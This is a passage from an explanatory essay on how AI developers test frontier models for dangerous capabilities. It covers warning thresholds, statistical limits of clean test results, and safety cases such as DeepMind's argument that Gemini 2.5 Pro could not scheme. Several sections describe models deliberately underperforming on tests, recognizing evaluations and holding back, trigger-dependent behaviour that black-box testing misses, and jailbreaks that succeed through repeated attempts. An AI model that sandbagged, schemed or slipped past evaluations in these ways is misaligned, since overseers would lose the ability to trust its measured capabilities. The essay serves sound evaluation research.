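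That may well be a better standard. When experts probed Gemini 3 Pro, it mostly saved people time and rarely gave a poorly resourced attacker enough detail to act on. Still, a large part of the difference between the two results came from moving the line, and anyone who compared them without knowing that would think the danger had receded. Google said so in its report and kept the safeguards on.

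In the same report, Google uses both senses of a yellow line. Besides setting alert thresholds, it labels a model that may already be dangerous as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (Critical Capability Level). When deciding whether to apply this label, Google includes a safety margin because its tests and its understanding of how attacks would happen are limited. It applies safeguards to a labeled model as if the model had reached the CCL.

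The wording changed again in October 2026. The summary of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, reports a significant increase in ability. Google wrote that it could not rule out that the model, without its safeguards, was "approaching" three thresholds: the critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information, and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Google added safeguards in response.

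"Cannot rule out approaching" is a weak statement if read literally, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, which means it was approaching the critical level. Google presumably meant something stronger, given the improvement in the model and the new safeguards. Mowshowitz took the summary to mean that the model had potentially crossed key thresholds, and he found the report's table of thresholds sloppy and confusing. To decide how much to rely on the safeguards, readers need to know whether Google found that the model was at the critical level, was near it, or might reach it before the next test.

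Mowshowitz sees developers everywhere moving toward holistic judgments, running many tests and then judging the results as a whole. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in a company that is only pretending to have one. This approach can take in evidence that a single score misses, but it gives outsiders no yellow line that they could see a model cross.

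### How policies set the buffer

Early policies measured the buffer in effective compute. Google roughly estimates that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The policies also set a time limit to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

| Policy | When to test | Size of the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every 3 months | Sixfold in effective compute |
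| Google, version 1.0 (2024) | Every sixfold increase, and every 3 months of fine-tuning | At least sixfold, or 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, 2025 | After a fourfold increase, or 6 months of accumulated improvements | No fixed multiple, but an informal forecast of results before the next round |
| Google, version 3.1 (2026) | Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, then after material increases in ability | "Marginally earlier" than the critical level |

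The two early policies left different safety margins. Under Anthropic's policy, a model that just missed the alarm was a factor of six below the red line. It could grow fourfold before the next test, which left a factor of 1.5 for anything else that went wrong. Google's testing interval and buffer were both sixfold, so a model just short of the alarm could reach the critical level as the next test began. Google's only allowance for error was its requirement for tests that it was confident the model would pass in time.

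One clear advantage of measuring in compute is that testing speeds up when training does. If effective compute grows tenfold in a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven months. If it grows a hundredfold, the same increase takes less than four. But safeguards take calendar time to build. If a security team needs eight months to protect a model's weights properly, a sixfold buffer is just long enough at the slower rate, where it lasts about nine months, but too short at the faster one, where it lasts less than five.

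A time limit also has to leave room for the tests, which take weeks. Anthropic finished one round three days late under its original three-month rule. By 2025 it had extended the limit to six months, which gave testers more time to do the work properly. But models could also improve for longer between tests, so the same yellow line would have offered less protection.

### Working out the distance

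For a yellow line in Google's sense, the buffer has to cover three things:

- how much models will improve before the next test;
- how much more people will later get out of the same model with better prompts, tools and training;
- how far the test may have understated the model's ability on the day.

When ability is measured by the length of the tasks a model can do, each of these is a multiplier, so

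yellow line = red line / (growth × elicitation gap × measurement error).

If ability doubles every D months and the next test is T months away, growth is 2^(T/D).

The red line from earlier is hacking tasks that would take a skilled person 32 hours. Suppose the length of task a model can manage doubles every four months, tests take place every six months, better elicitation would double the length, and the measurement is exact for now. Over six months, the length grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. Doubling that to account for elicitation gives about 5.7, and 32 hours divided by 5.7 is about 5.7 hours. (The two 5.7s are a coincidence.) A model that manages 5.7-hour tasks today could reach 16 hours by the next test, and better elicitation could then raise that to 32.

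| Ability doubles every | Growth in 6 months | Growth × elicitation gap | Yellow line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 | 3.4 | 9.5 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 5.7 | 5.7 hours |
| 2 months | 8 | 16 | 2 hours |

The yellow line depends heavily on the assumed pace of progress. If a developer assumed a doubling time of four months when the true figure was two, it would set the line at 5.7 hours instead of 2. A model that scored just below that line would reach 45-hour tasks by the next test, well past the red line even without better elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found performance doubling every eight months in some areas, which would put the line at 9.5 hours if that rate applied to this kind of task. But if progress is speeding up, an average over past years is a poor basis for a safety margin.

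Allowing for measurement error and preparation time lowers the yellow line further. If the test might understate the model's ability by a factor of 1.5, the line in the middle case falls from 5.7 hours to 3.8. The calculation so far ensures only that the warning comes before the model reaches the red line, possibly just a day before. If the safeguards take three months to build, the buffer has to cover nine months of growth instead of six, and the line falls from 5.7 hours to 3.4.

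A two-hour yellow line may be too low to be useful, because every new model might cross it. Testing more often is usually better. If ability doubles every two months, testing every three months instead of every six would raise the yellow line to 5.7 hours, because the distance between the lines depends on the testing interval divided by the doubling time. A developer that builds its safeguards early needs less warning, so it can also set a higher yellow line.

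The elicitation gap varies by danger. Google argues that most of its tests need to be conservative because outsiders may put far more effort into getting dangerous help from its models than its own testers do. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to work much harder at that than Google does. For that capability, it may look at how much its models already speed up its own work, and the multiplier could be close to 1.

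Developers also have to avoid counting the same improvement twice. If the doubling time comes from the best results that anyone achieved with each model, it already includes some gains from better tools and prompts. Multiplying by the full elicitation gap would then make the buffer too large. Measured gaps vary widely from task to task, so a single factor of two is a placeholder.

The yellow line for the present model leaves out growth. With the same elicitation gap and exact measurement, it is 32 divided by 2, or 16 hours, as in the earlier example. If a company reports one yellow line without saying which of these multipliers it includes, readers can't tell whether 10 hours is comfortable or alarming.

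### Tests that miss

All this assumes that testing detects when a model crosses the line. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of testing over time that drops this assumption. In the paper's simulations, testing can give biased estimates of how dangerous AI systems are or take a long time to detect that a model has crossed a threshold. The paper attributes both failures to uncertainty about how abilities develop and to competition between developers.

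A simple calculation shows why the lag matters for a buffer. Suppose a model is tested every six months, and each test has a 70% chance of detecting that it is past the yellow line. A model that crosses at a random moment waits an average of three months for its first test. Missed detections add 6 × 0.3/0.7 months, or about 2.6, so the expected lag is about 5.6 months. Raising the detection rate to 95% would cut the lag to 3.3 months. Running the original test every three months instead would cut it to 2.8 months.

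That last figure is too optimistic in practice, because it is calculated as if the tests were independent. Repeating a test helps if the testers missed the ability by chance, but if they missed it because they didn't think of the right tool, they will probably miss it again three months later.

### Lines that restrict the model now

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, uses both yellow and red lines in the framework it published in 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organization. The yellow lines are early-warning indicators and the red lines are intolerable thresholds. Together they define three zones. In the green zone, a developer may deploy a model as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control deployment. In the red zone, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

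So a yellow line here limits what the developer may do with the present model, as a Tracked Capability Level does. When the laboratory tested a range of leading models in July 2025, none crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none did for cyberattacks. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory couldn't rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, so it was unsure even about the line that is supposed to give warning while the red line is still in doubt.

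The EU's Code of Practice requires something very like a buffer, though it doesn't require a yellow line. Companies that sign it must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in ability after the assessment, for weaknesses in the assessment such as poor elicitation, and for safeguards that people might get around. The first two correspond to the multipliers above. The third isn't in the formula because a yellow line concerns what a model can do, while the Code concerns the risk that remains after safeguards. The Code gives no figures, so a company must justify its own.

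### Abilities that arrive suddenly

A buffer is useful only if models pass through it, and Barnett and Thiergart warned that a dangerous ability may arrive between one test and the next. Anthropic conceded in 2024 that each new generation of models had emergent capabilities, which made the next generation unusually hard to predict. It wrote that dangerous abilities would ideally grow smoothly with scale.

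Some sudden jumps in results come from the scoring. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack 11% of the time. At 90% per step it completes the attack 35% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. If only completed attacks were recorded, the model would appear to go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, while its success rate on each step rose by 15 percentage points. Scoring the steps gives earlier warning, as it does on an overly hard test, so the yellow line should be based on reliability per step rather than the number of completed attacks.

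Other jumps are real. A new training method might greatly improve a model's ability to plan, or one missing skill might have been holding back several others. Scoring each step of a task won't help if the model goes straight from failing the first step to completing all ten. A developer can catch such a jump before release by testing during training. In 2024, Anthropic did this whenever a model in training had reached four times the compute of the last one tested. A developer can also base the buffer on the largest improvement it has seen between tests, rather than the average. If the length of task a model can do doubles in four generations out of five and grows eightfold in the fifth, a buffer sized for doubling will fail once every five generations.

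Neither measure guarantees a warning. A buffer sized for the largest jump so far doesn't protect against a larger one, and a developer that expects such jumps would do better to build the safeguards before it trains the model than to rely on an alarm. Where progress has been steadier, partial scores are usually the most useful evidence. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 older cyber challenges and none of the 13 newer ones. Judging from those totals alone, the next model could have solved one of the 13 or ten. Data on how far Gemini 3 Pro got into each of the 13 before it failed would have narrowed that range.

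## How much evidence a clean result carries

Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 newer cyber challenges from start to finish. The strength of this result as evidence of safety depends on how often a dangerous model would get the same score. It is strong evidence if a dangerous model would almost always solve at least one challenge, but very weak evidence if such a model would usually solve none.

### Likelihood ratios

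The likelihood ratio measures how much evidence a result carries. It is the chance of getting the result from a dangerous model divided by the chance of getting it from a safe one. For a clean result, the ratio is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, the factor used to update the odds of danger in the earlier example of 1,000 models. That example assumed a sensitivity of 95%, but when a test consists of many separate trials, testers can calculate the ratio from the number of trials.

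Suppose a dangerous model produces harmful output in a share p_unsafe of trials, and an acceptable model in a smaller share, p_safe. The dangerous model gets through one trial cleanly with probability 1 − p_unsafe, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p_unsafe)ⁿ. The same reasoning applies to the acceptable model, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

[(1 − p_unsafe) / (1 − p_safe)]ⁿ.

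Bandana Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies this formula to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, and assumes that the acceptable rate is half the dangerous one. If the dangerous rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and a clean result lowers the probability of danger from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%. A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because even a dangerous model would often pass the test without showing it.

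### The rule of three

Testers often have no idea what the two rates are. They can still ask how high the true rate could be before a clean result would be surprising, which by convention means a chance of 5% or less. The limit is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, explains that drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the rate of side effects that nobody saw in a trial. If none of 300 patients had a seizure, the upper limit on the seizure rate is about 1 in 100.

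For zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts, Kaur gives an exact limit of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. For zero successes in 13 challenges, the exact formula gives 21%, so a model that could solve one in five such challenges might still have scored zero.

That second limit assumes that the 13 challenges are a random sample of a larger stock. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Gemini 3 Pro's score on the fixed set is known to be zero. The uncertainty is about the challenges that were left out, which are the ones that matter to an official worried about real attacks.

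A limit of 0.57% does not mean that the rate is probably close to zero. Kaur calculates that a model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass the 520-prompt test 59.4% of the time. If such a model received a million requests like those in the test, it would produce about a thousand harmful outputs.

The upper limit is also not a best guess of the true rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on medical scans. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in its first 167. By the rule of three, the new agent's rate could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old one's. But a doctor might already have expected the two agents to be about equally safe, and been 95% sure that the new one's rate was below 0.75%. After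 the 167 patients, she would be 95% sure that it was below 0.11%.

AI testers have less useful prior evidence than testers of contrast agents do. An old contrast agent is a fair guide to a new one, but developers train a new AI model specifically to do things the old one couldn't.

Treating the upper limit as an estimate can also make a danger look smaller. The newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians was the first baby to test positive in a screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the test's false-alarm rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. A more realistic estimate of the false-alarm rate gave 5.3%. AI testers would make the same mistake if they used a cautious upper limit on their own test's false-alarm rate to discount a real alarm.

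### A clean sheet against a single failure

Kaur also compares a clean result with one that has exactly one harmful output. With 520 prompts, a dangerous rate of 0.1% and a safe rate of 0.05%, the single failure multiplies the odds of danger by 1.54 and the clean result multiplies them by 0.77, so the failure is stronger evidence. If the safe rate stays at half the dangerous rate, the two are equally strong when the dangerous rate is about 0.133%, and the clean result is stronger above that. This threshold falls as the test grows, to about 0.0007% with 100,000 prompts.

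At a dangerous rate of 1%, a dangerous model would average about five failures in 520 prompts and an acceptable model between two and three, so a single failure is evidence for the acceptable model. The paper correctly states that a clean result then carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure, but both results are evidence for the acceptable model. A clean result outweighs a failure that is evidence for the dangerous model only when the dangerous rate is between 0.133% and about 0.27%.

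The comparison also concerns how often a model does something harmful. When the question is instead whether the model can do it at all, one reproduced success is much stronger evidence than a set of clean results. If a test reports a false success 5% of the time, a reproduced success can multiply the odds that the model has the capability by as much as 20. No number of clean results on a very rare event changes the odds nearly as much.

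### What a mistake costs

How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times worse than needlessly delaying a safe one. Release makes sense only if the odds of danger are no higher than 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, a clean result has to bring them all the way down, so its likelihood ratio can't be more than 0.01. In general, the ratio has to be no higher than

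1 / (cost ratio × starting odds).

Kaur calculates how many clean trials are needed. For the last two rows, Kaur again assumes the acceptable rate is half the dangerous one.

| Standard for a clean result | Dangerous rate 1% | Dangerous rate 0.1% | Dangerous rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Missed danger 10 times worse than delay, even odds | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
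| Missed danger 100 times worse than delay, even odds | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions. That is enough to meet the strictest of these standards for a danger that shows up once in 100 trials, but too few to meet any of them for a danger that shows up once in 1,000.

The number of trials needed depends heavily on the starting odds. If the developer thinks the chance of danger is 10% before testing, the ratio only has to reach 0.09, and the number of trials needed falls from 9,204 to about 4,800. Outsiders should ask where the starting odds came from, because a developer can nearly halve the number of trials by being optimistic beforehand.

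The assumed gap between the acceptable and dangerous rates matters as much. Kaur set the dangerous rate at twice the acceptable one because safety reports often claim that harmful output fell by half. That suits a test of how often a model gives in to bad requests. For a capability, the natural comparison is with a model that can't do the task at all, so the acceptable rate is zero. At a dangerous rate of 0.1%, about 4,600 clean trials would then be enough, instead of 9,204. If the acceptable rate were 90% of the dangerous one, the test would need about 46,000.

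For very rare dangers, larger tests stop being practical. If testers can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can't halve the odds once the dangerous rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is that rare, because nobody has good estimates. Testers can instead count a more common event, for example by having judges flag borderline answers or by scoring the separate steps of an attack. They then have to argue that the common event is a good sign of the rare one.

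### Prompts that are too much alike

All of these calculations assume independent trials. But people who write test sets often start from a few templates and reword them, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next nine. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation within a family. Suppose the 520 prompts come in 52 families of ten. If the model treats every prompt in a family the same way, ρ is 1 and the test has 52 trials, as one would expect. If ρ is only 0.1, it has about 274. With families of 25 and the same correlation it has about 153, and the rule-of-three limit rises from roughly 0.6% to 2%. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends modeling the correlation directly when it is large.

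Sampling several answers to each prompt raises a similar problem. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal in 4 of 328 cases. Kaur points out that each case was a prompt with five sampled responses, so there were 1,640 responses in all. Users receive individual responses, but Anthropic counted prompts and didn't publish the number of harmful responses. For one of the four prompts, about half of the samples were harmful, so the five samples were clearly not independent trials.

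### Expert campaigns and positive controls

An expert who probes a model for a week may send it hundreds of messages, each shaped by the last answer. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. If the expert starts with a bad idea about how to get the information, all the messages may fail for the same reason. A second trial needs a different expert who starts again without seeing the first one's notes.

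One trial of this kind can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Kaur calculates that a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to match it at a dangerous rate of 0.1%. Three independent failures would cut the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of 729.

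Suppose the experts are so persistent, or the judges so lenient, that campaigns also succeed against 85% of acceptable models. A failure then has a ratio of 0.10/0.15, or two thirds. Even five failures in a row would cut the odds less than one failure did before. So a high success rate against dangerous models, which testers tend to advertise, is not enough to make a failed campaign reassuring.

Testers have to estimate both rates. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The equivalent check in AI testing uses a positive control, a model known to have the ability. Testers run their whole procedure on it and record how often they bring out the ability. If they usually fail with the control, failing with the new model is almost no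 evidence that it lacks the ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the resulting rate.

The control's success rate is also uncertain when the sample is small. If nine out of ten teams succeed with the control, the estimated rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 61%. If it is 61%, and the success rate for acceptable models is 10%, a failed campaign cuts the odds that the new model is dangerous by a factor of 2.3 instead of 9. For the worst dangers, where no model may yet have the ability, testers have to use a control on a harmless task they believe is equally hard. The control also has to behave like the new model under test. If the new model recognizes the test and holds back while the control doesn't, the rate measured with the control is too high for the new model.

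### A statistical test for absence

Experimenters usually assume that there is no effect and look for evidence against that assumption. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) reverses the assumption. Testers choose a threshold rate and assume that the model succeeds at least that often. They may conclude that the capability is absent at that rate only if the model succeeds too few times to be consistent with the assumption.

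To show that a model's success rate is below 1%, with the usual 5% chance of error, testers need 299 trials with no successes, or 473 trials if they allow one success. With fewer than 299 trials, even a result of no successes isn't enough. Twenty trials can't support even a claim that the rate is below 5%, because a model with a true rate of 5% would fail all 20 trials 36% of the time.

A harmless model can also fail this test by bad luck. If its true success rate is 0.1%, it will complete 299 trials without a success only 74% of the time. Testers can raise the test's power, which is its chance of reaching the right conclusion in such a case, by running more trials and tolerating a few successes.

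Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a capability was absent were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. The models may well have lacked the capabilities, but the evaluations were too small to show it.

Testers can run fewer trials by checking the result as they go. In a sequential probability ratio test, they update the likelihood ratio after every trial and stop when it crosses one of two limits. Suppose they want to distinguish a 5% success rate from a 1% rate, with a 5% chance of error in either direction. Every failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.96, and every success multiplies them by 5. After 72 failures in a row, the testers can stop and accept the lower rate. One success adds about 40 trials, and two successes in the first eight trials end the test in favor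 of the higher rate. A fixed test with the same error rates takes 181 trials. The sequential test averages about 110 when the lower rate is true, which fits Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's finding that the method saves up to 40%.

The saving is legitimate because the testers fix the stopping rule in advance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues note that audits in which people choose cases as they go often cover only 10 to 50 cases, and that the auditors decide partway through when to stop. Someone who stops running trials once the score looks reassuring can't use the ordinary formulas.

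Developers also test for several dangers at once. If a model had ten dangerous capabilities, each right at its threshold, and each test had a 5% chance of missing the capability it checks for, the chance of at least one miss would be 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of the ten must meet a 0.5% standard. At a 1% threshold, that takes 528 clean trials instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a version of the Simes correction, which ranks the results and sets a looser standard for each one after the strongest.

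### Equivalence testing

The same reversal applies to experiments that compare two groups. Suppose researchers ask 200 beginners to grow a harmless strain of yeast, half of them with a model's help. Fourteen succeed with the model and ten without it. The difference is not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 13, which would more than double the number of people who succeed. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from this result that the model doesn't help.

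In an equivalence test, the researchers first decide how large a difference they could ignore, say 5 points in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gain of more than 5 points and one to rule out a loss of more than 5. They may call the groups equivalent only if both tests succeed. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5. In the yeast trial, the interval runs from about −4 to +12, so the groups can't be called equivalent. With 1,000 people in each group and success rates of 11% and 10%, the interval would run from about −1 to +3, and they could be. Someone worried only about danger can skip the test for a loss.

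Vaccaro, Song and colleagues recommend equivalence tests whenever a trial of this kind finds no significant effect (*Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, 2026). They also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because they think missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for claims of new effects. The stricter level protects against false alarms, but it also makes a finding of "no significant effect" more likely and therefore even weaker evidence of safety.

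Vaccaro and colleagues also advise against strict corrections for multiple tests. Their advice seems to contradict Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's because the two papers start from opposite assumptions. A Bonferroni correction makes it harder to report a danger if researchers start by assuming that a model gives no help, but harder to declare the model safe if they start by assuming that the capability is present.

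The weak point of an equivalence test is the margin. A developer that chooses the margin after seeing the data can make almost any trial show equivalence. Even a margin set in advance is a judgment about how much extra harm is tolerable, which can't be derived from statistics.

### Attackers who try again

The rule of three always gives an upper bound, but only on how often a particular procedure succeeds with a particular model. This is compatible with Barnett and Thiergart's point that a failure sets no upper bound on a model's abilities.

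The official who cleared the weights after the network test read the statistics correctly. A score of 4 out of 40 puts the 95% upper limit on the model's success rate at about 21%, far below the developer's threshold of 50%.

The later test allowed ten attempts at each network, which could explain most of the jump from 4 to 23 even without the better tools. If the model had a 10% chance of breaking into any network on each attempt, ten independent attempts at each would have got it into about 26 of them. If it could always break into four networks and never into the other 36, ten attempts would still have got it into only four. The original score fits both cases. NIST's report separates these two kinds of variation, between questions and within a question. Testers can do this only if they run each task more than once.

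Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this kind of variation in requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Each wording of a request had its own probability of getting a harmful answer, and much of the risk came from the few wordings with the highest probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities in a small sample and extended it to much larger numbers of requests. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. A developer can therefore learn something about rare failures that never happened in its tests. But the forecasts rely on later requests resembling the tested ones, and a real attacker would change the wording after each refusal.

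Even an attacker who never adapts can retry. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of a request that works 1% of the time and so has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent attempts. After 520 clean trials, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at 0.57%, but at that rate an attacker with 520 attempts would have a 95% chance of success. To keep the attacker's chance below 5%, testers need about 58 clean trials for every attempt the attacker can make, or more than 5,000 for an attacker with 90 attempts.

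Real attempts are rarely independent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that repeating nearly the same prompt, sampling varied prompts, and adapting to each answer produce different curves of success over repeated attempts. The attacker also has to recognize a success. Someone breaking into a network knows at once when an attempt has worked. A novice with 90 laboratory protocols, one of which is right, may have no way to tell which it is and might need months to try them all. So the retry calculation is much more alarming for hacking than for biology, unless the model can also pick out the right protocol.

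Running more trials can't show how a model behaves on a kind of task that testers never sample. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) treats a capability as a claim about a whole family of tasks. Random sampling gives a sound estimate of a model's average performance across the family, whatever the model's internals, but it can't guarantee that there are no exceptions. A family might have a million tasks, with the model behaving differently on only ten of them. In a test for danger, those ten might be the attacks that work. Testers choosing at random would need on the order of 100,000 trials to have a good chance of finding one.

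Such exceptions may also be more common in real use than in the test. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that testers who see only a model's outputs can't reliably estimate its risk if its behavior depends on a trigger they rarely encounter. Suppose one test prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, but half of all users include it in their requests. A test of 520 prompts would have a 59% chance of missing the trigger, while a few dozen real requests would almost certainly include it. Adding another 520 prompts from the same source would lower the chance of missing it to 35%.

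## The argument from a low score to an absent capability

Even with unlimited trials and perfect sampling, testers would know only how a model does on the tasks in their set, and those tasks are harmless by design. To conclude from a low score that a model can't help someone build a weapon, a developer has to establish five things:

1. The harm requires a certain ability.
2. The test measures that ability.
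3. The testers brought out the model's best performance.
4. The score lies below a threshold that someone has justified.
5. All of this stays true for as long as anyone relies on the decision.

If all five premises are true, the model can't cause that harm. If one is false, the model may still be harmless, but the score no longer shows it. A developer who is 90% sure of each premise, independently of the others, can be only 59% sure of all five. To be 95% sure of all five, it would need to be about 99% sure of each.

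Safety researchers call this an inability argument. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines it as an argument that a model couldn't carry out a dangerous action even if it were motivated to and nothing else stood in its way. Testers can argue this directly, by having the model attempt something very close to the action, or indirectly, by showing that it lacks a skill the action requires.

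Direct tests can be very expensive. For manipulation, the paper's example of a sufficient result is 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Even if the model never succeeds, reaching that confidence takes about 4,600 trials per task, and realistic trials need a person for the model to manipulate. An indirect argument is cheaper, but it depends much more on the first two premises.

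### Hacking exercises as a rule-out test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 contains an indirect argument from a low score to an absent capability. In nine of its hacking exercises, the model had to find a flaw in insecure software on a remote server and use it to gain control. Anthropic called these exercises "effective rule-out evaluations", reasoning that a model without these skills would be unlikely to run an attack alone or to give experts meaningful help. Real systems usually run more complex software, and their owners update them quickly and resist repeated attempts to break in. A model that can't manage the exercises should therefore do even worse against real systems.

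This is a good argument for sophisticated attacks, because it is hard to see how a model could take over a well-defended network without being able to exploit a flaw in a much simpler program. But many attackers get in with a stolen password or a convincing email, and a model could help with either while failing all nine exercises. Web applications are another route. Anthropic's own document describes them as the largest target for mass cybercrime and says a model could be useful there even with a moderate success rate. Claude Opus 4 solved 12 of the 15 web exercises. So the first premise may hold for only some kinds of attack, and a developer has to name the kind it is ruling out.

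The second premise looks safer, because Anthropic designed its exercises with outside experts to be harder than public ones and closer to real attacks. But a model does the exercises alone, so they are better evidence that it can't attack by itself than that it can't help a skilled person. For example, a model that finds the flaw in an hour but can't write the code to exploit it scores zero, even though it would have saved a day's work for an expert who could write that code.

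Neither model failed the test. Claude Opus 4 solved five of the nine exercises and Claude Sonnet 4 solved three, where an exercise counted as solved if the model succeeded in any of 30 attempts. Anthropic had written that *consistent* success was probably the minimum for meaningful help, but it gave no number, and its policy set no formal threshold for hacking at any safety level. It concluded from its cyber tests as a whole that the models "do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities". This is a weaker claim than saying the models lack such capabilities, and it was probably the strongest claim Anthropic could make after those scores.

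### DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't scheme

Google DeepMind published a much fuller inability argument in May 2025. DeepMind set out to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, could not do severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend), even if it had such goals. This approach is attractive because it avoids the harder problem of proving that the model's goals are good.

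In the first of the safety case's two parts, Google DeepMind argued that a model would need basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research, or decisions. It reasoned that ordinary oversight had stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as skilled as those employees.

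In the second part, DeepMind reported results from eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed too many of the awareness tests to reach the pass mark and did worse than people on the stealth tests. DeepMind judged the model "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming.

Because the harm was supposed to require both stealth and awareness, DeepMind needed to show only that the model lacked one of them. Its conclusion could therefore hold even if it was wrong about the other. Suppose it had a 10% chance of being wrong about each. If the errors were independent, the chance of being wrong about both would be 1%. But if half of each 10% came from a shared cause, such as a model that deliberately did badly on all sixteen tests, the chance of being wrong about both would be at least 5%.

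Eleven months later, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reported an independent assessment. Six people worked on it about a day a week for three months. They tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy, a technique safety engineers use to offset the bias of whoever wrote the safety case. They praised DeepMind for releasing its tests and for being unusually open about the weak points in its argument.

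The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research, and they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. Some of their complaints, such as the lack of a formal log of hazards, would matter much less for a research paper. Others apply either way, including that DeepMind never defined "severe harm" or said whether "internal deployment" meant its own teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

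### Severe harm without great stealth

Many people inside a company could seriously damage it, so the company uses code review, access controls and logs to limit the risk. If those controls work on people, a model under the same controls should need to be exceptionally good at hiding to do much harm. Google's framework includes a similar premise. It defines a critical level as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm, and Google identifies that set by studying the "main foreseeable paths" to the harm. If Google has foreseen every important path, the premise is true by definition.

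The reviewers looked for paths that DeepMind had missed and found two in the history of ordinary software failures. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost perhaps $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In each case, one bad change got past the normal controls without anyone needing stealth, and reached a system with enormous influence.

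The Knight Capital example is weaker than it looks because it doesn't meet the definition of severe harm the reviewers used in their own analysis, which was losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Knight lost less than $500 million and nobody died, so only CrowdStrike meets the definition.

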